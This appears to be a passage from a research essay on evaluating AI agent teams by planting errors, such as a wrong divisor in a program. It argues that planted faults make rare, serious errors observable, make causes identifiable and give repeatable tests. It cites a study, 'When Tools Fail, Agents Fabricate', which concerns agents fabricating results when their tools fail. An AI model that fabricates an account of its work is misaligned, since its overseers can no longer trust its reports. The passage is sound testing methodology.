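Simple injection remains useful even with these remedies. If an error occurs naturally once in 1,000 runs, an experimenter would need about 50,000 runs to observe it 50 times, but could plant it 50 times in 50 runs. This matters most for rare errors with serious consequences, which a test weighted by natural frequency would almost entirely omit.

Choosing at random which runs receive an error also makes causes easier to identify. Natural errors tend to come with hard tasks, confusing instructions or long conversations, any of which could explain why a team did not recover. If a program randomly gives some runs a wrong divisor, those runs should otherwise be like the rest on average. Weighting the results does not remove this advantage, as long as the experimenter chooses runs at random within each kind of error and applies the weights afterwards.

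A simple fault is also easy to repeat. *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* uses real files, databases and shell commands in its tests, but injects the fault at the same specified tool call for every model. A developer can run such a test after every change to an agent team and compare results over months, while a set of replayed errors would need replacing as the team changed.

Failing a simple test can be more informative than passing it. If the pulse team misses a single wrong divisor, even though the coder can write the correct program and the tester has a file that exposes the mistake, its checking is clearly weak. If the team catches the divisor, it may still forget the zeros, so passing doesn't show that its checking is strong.
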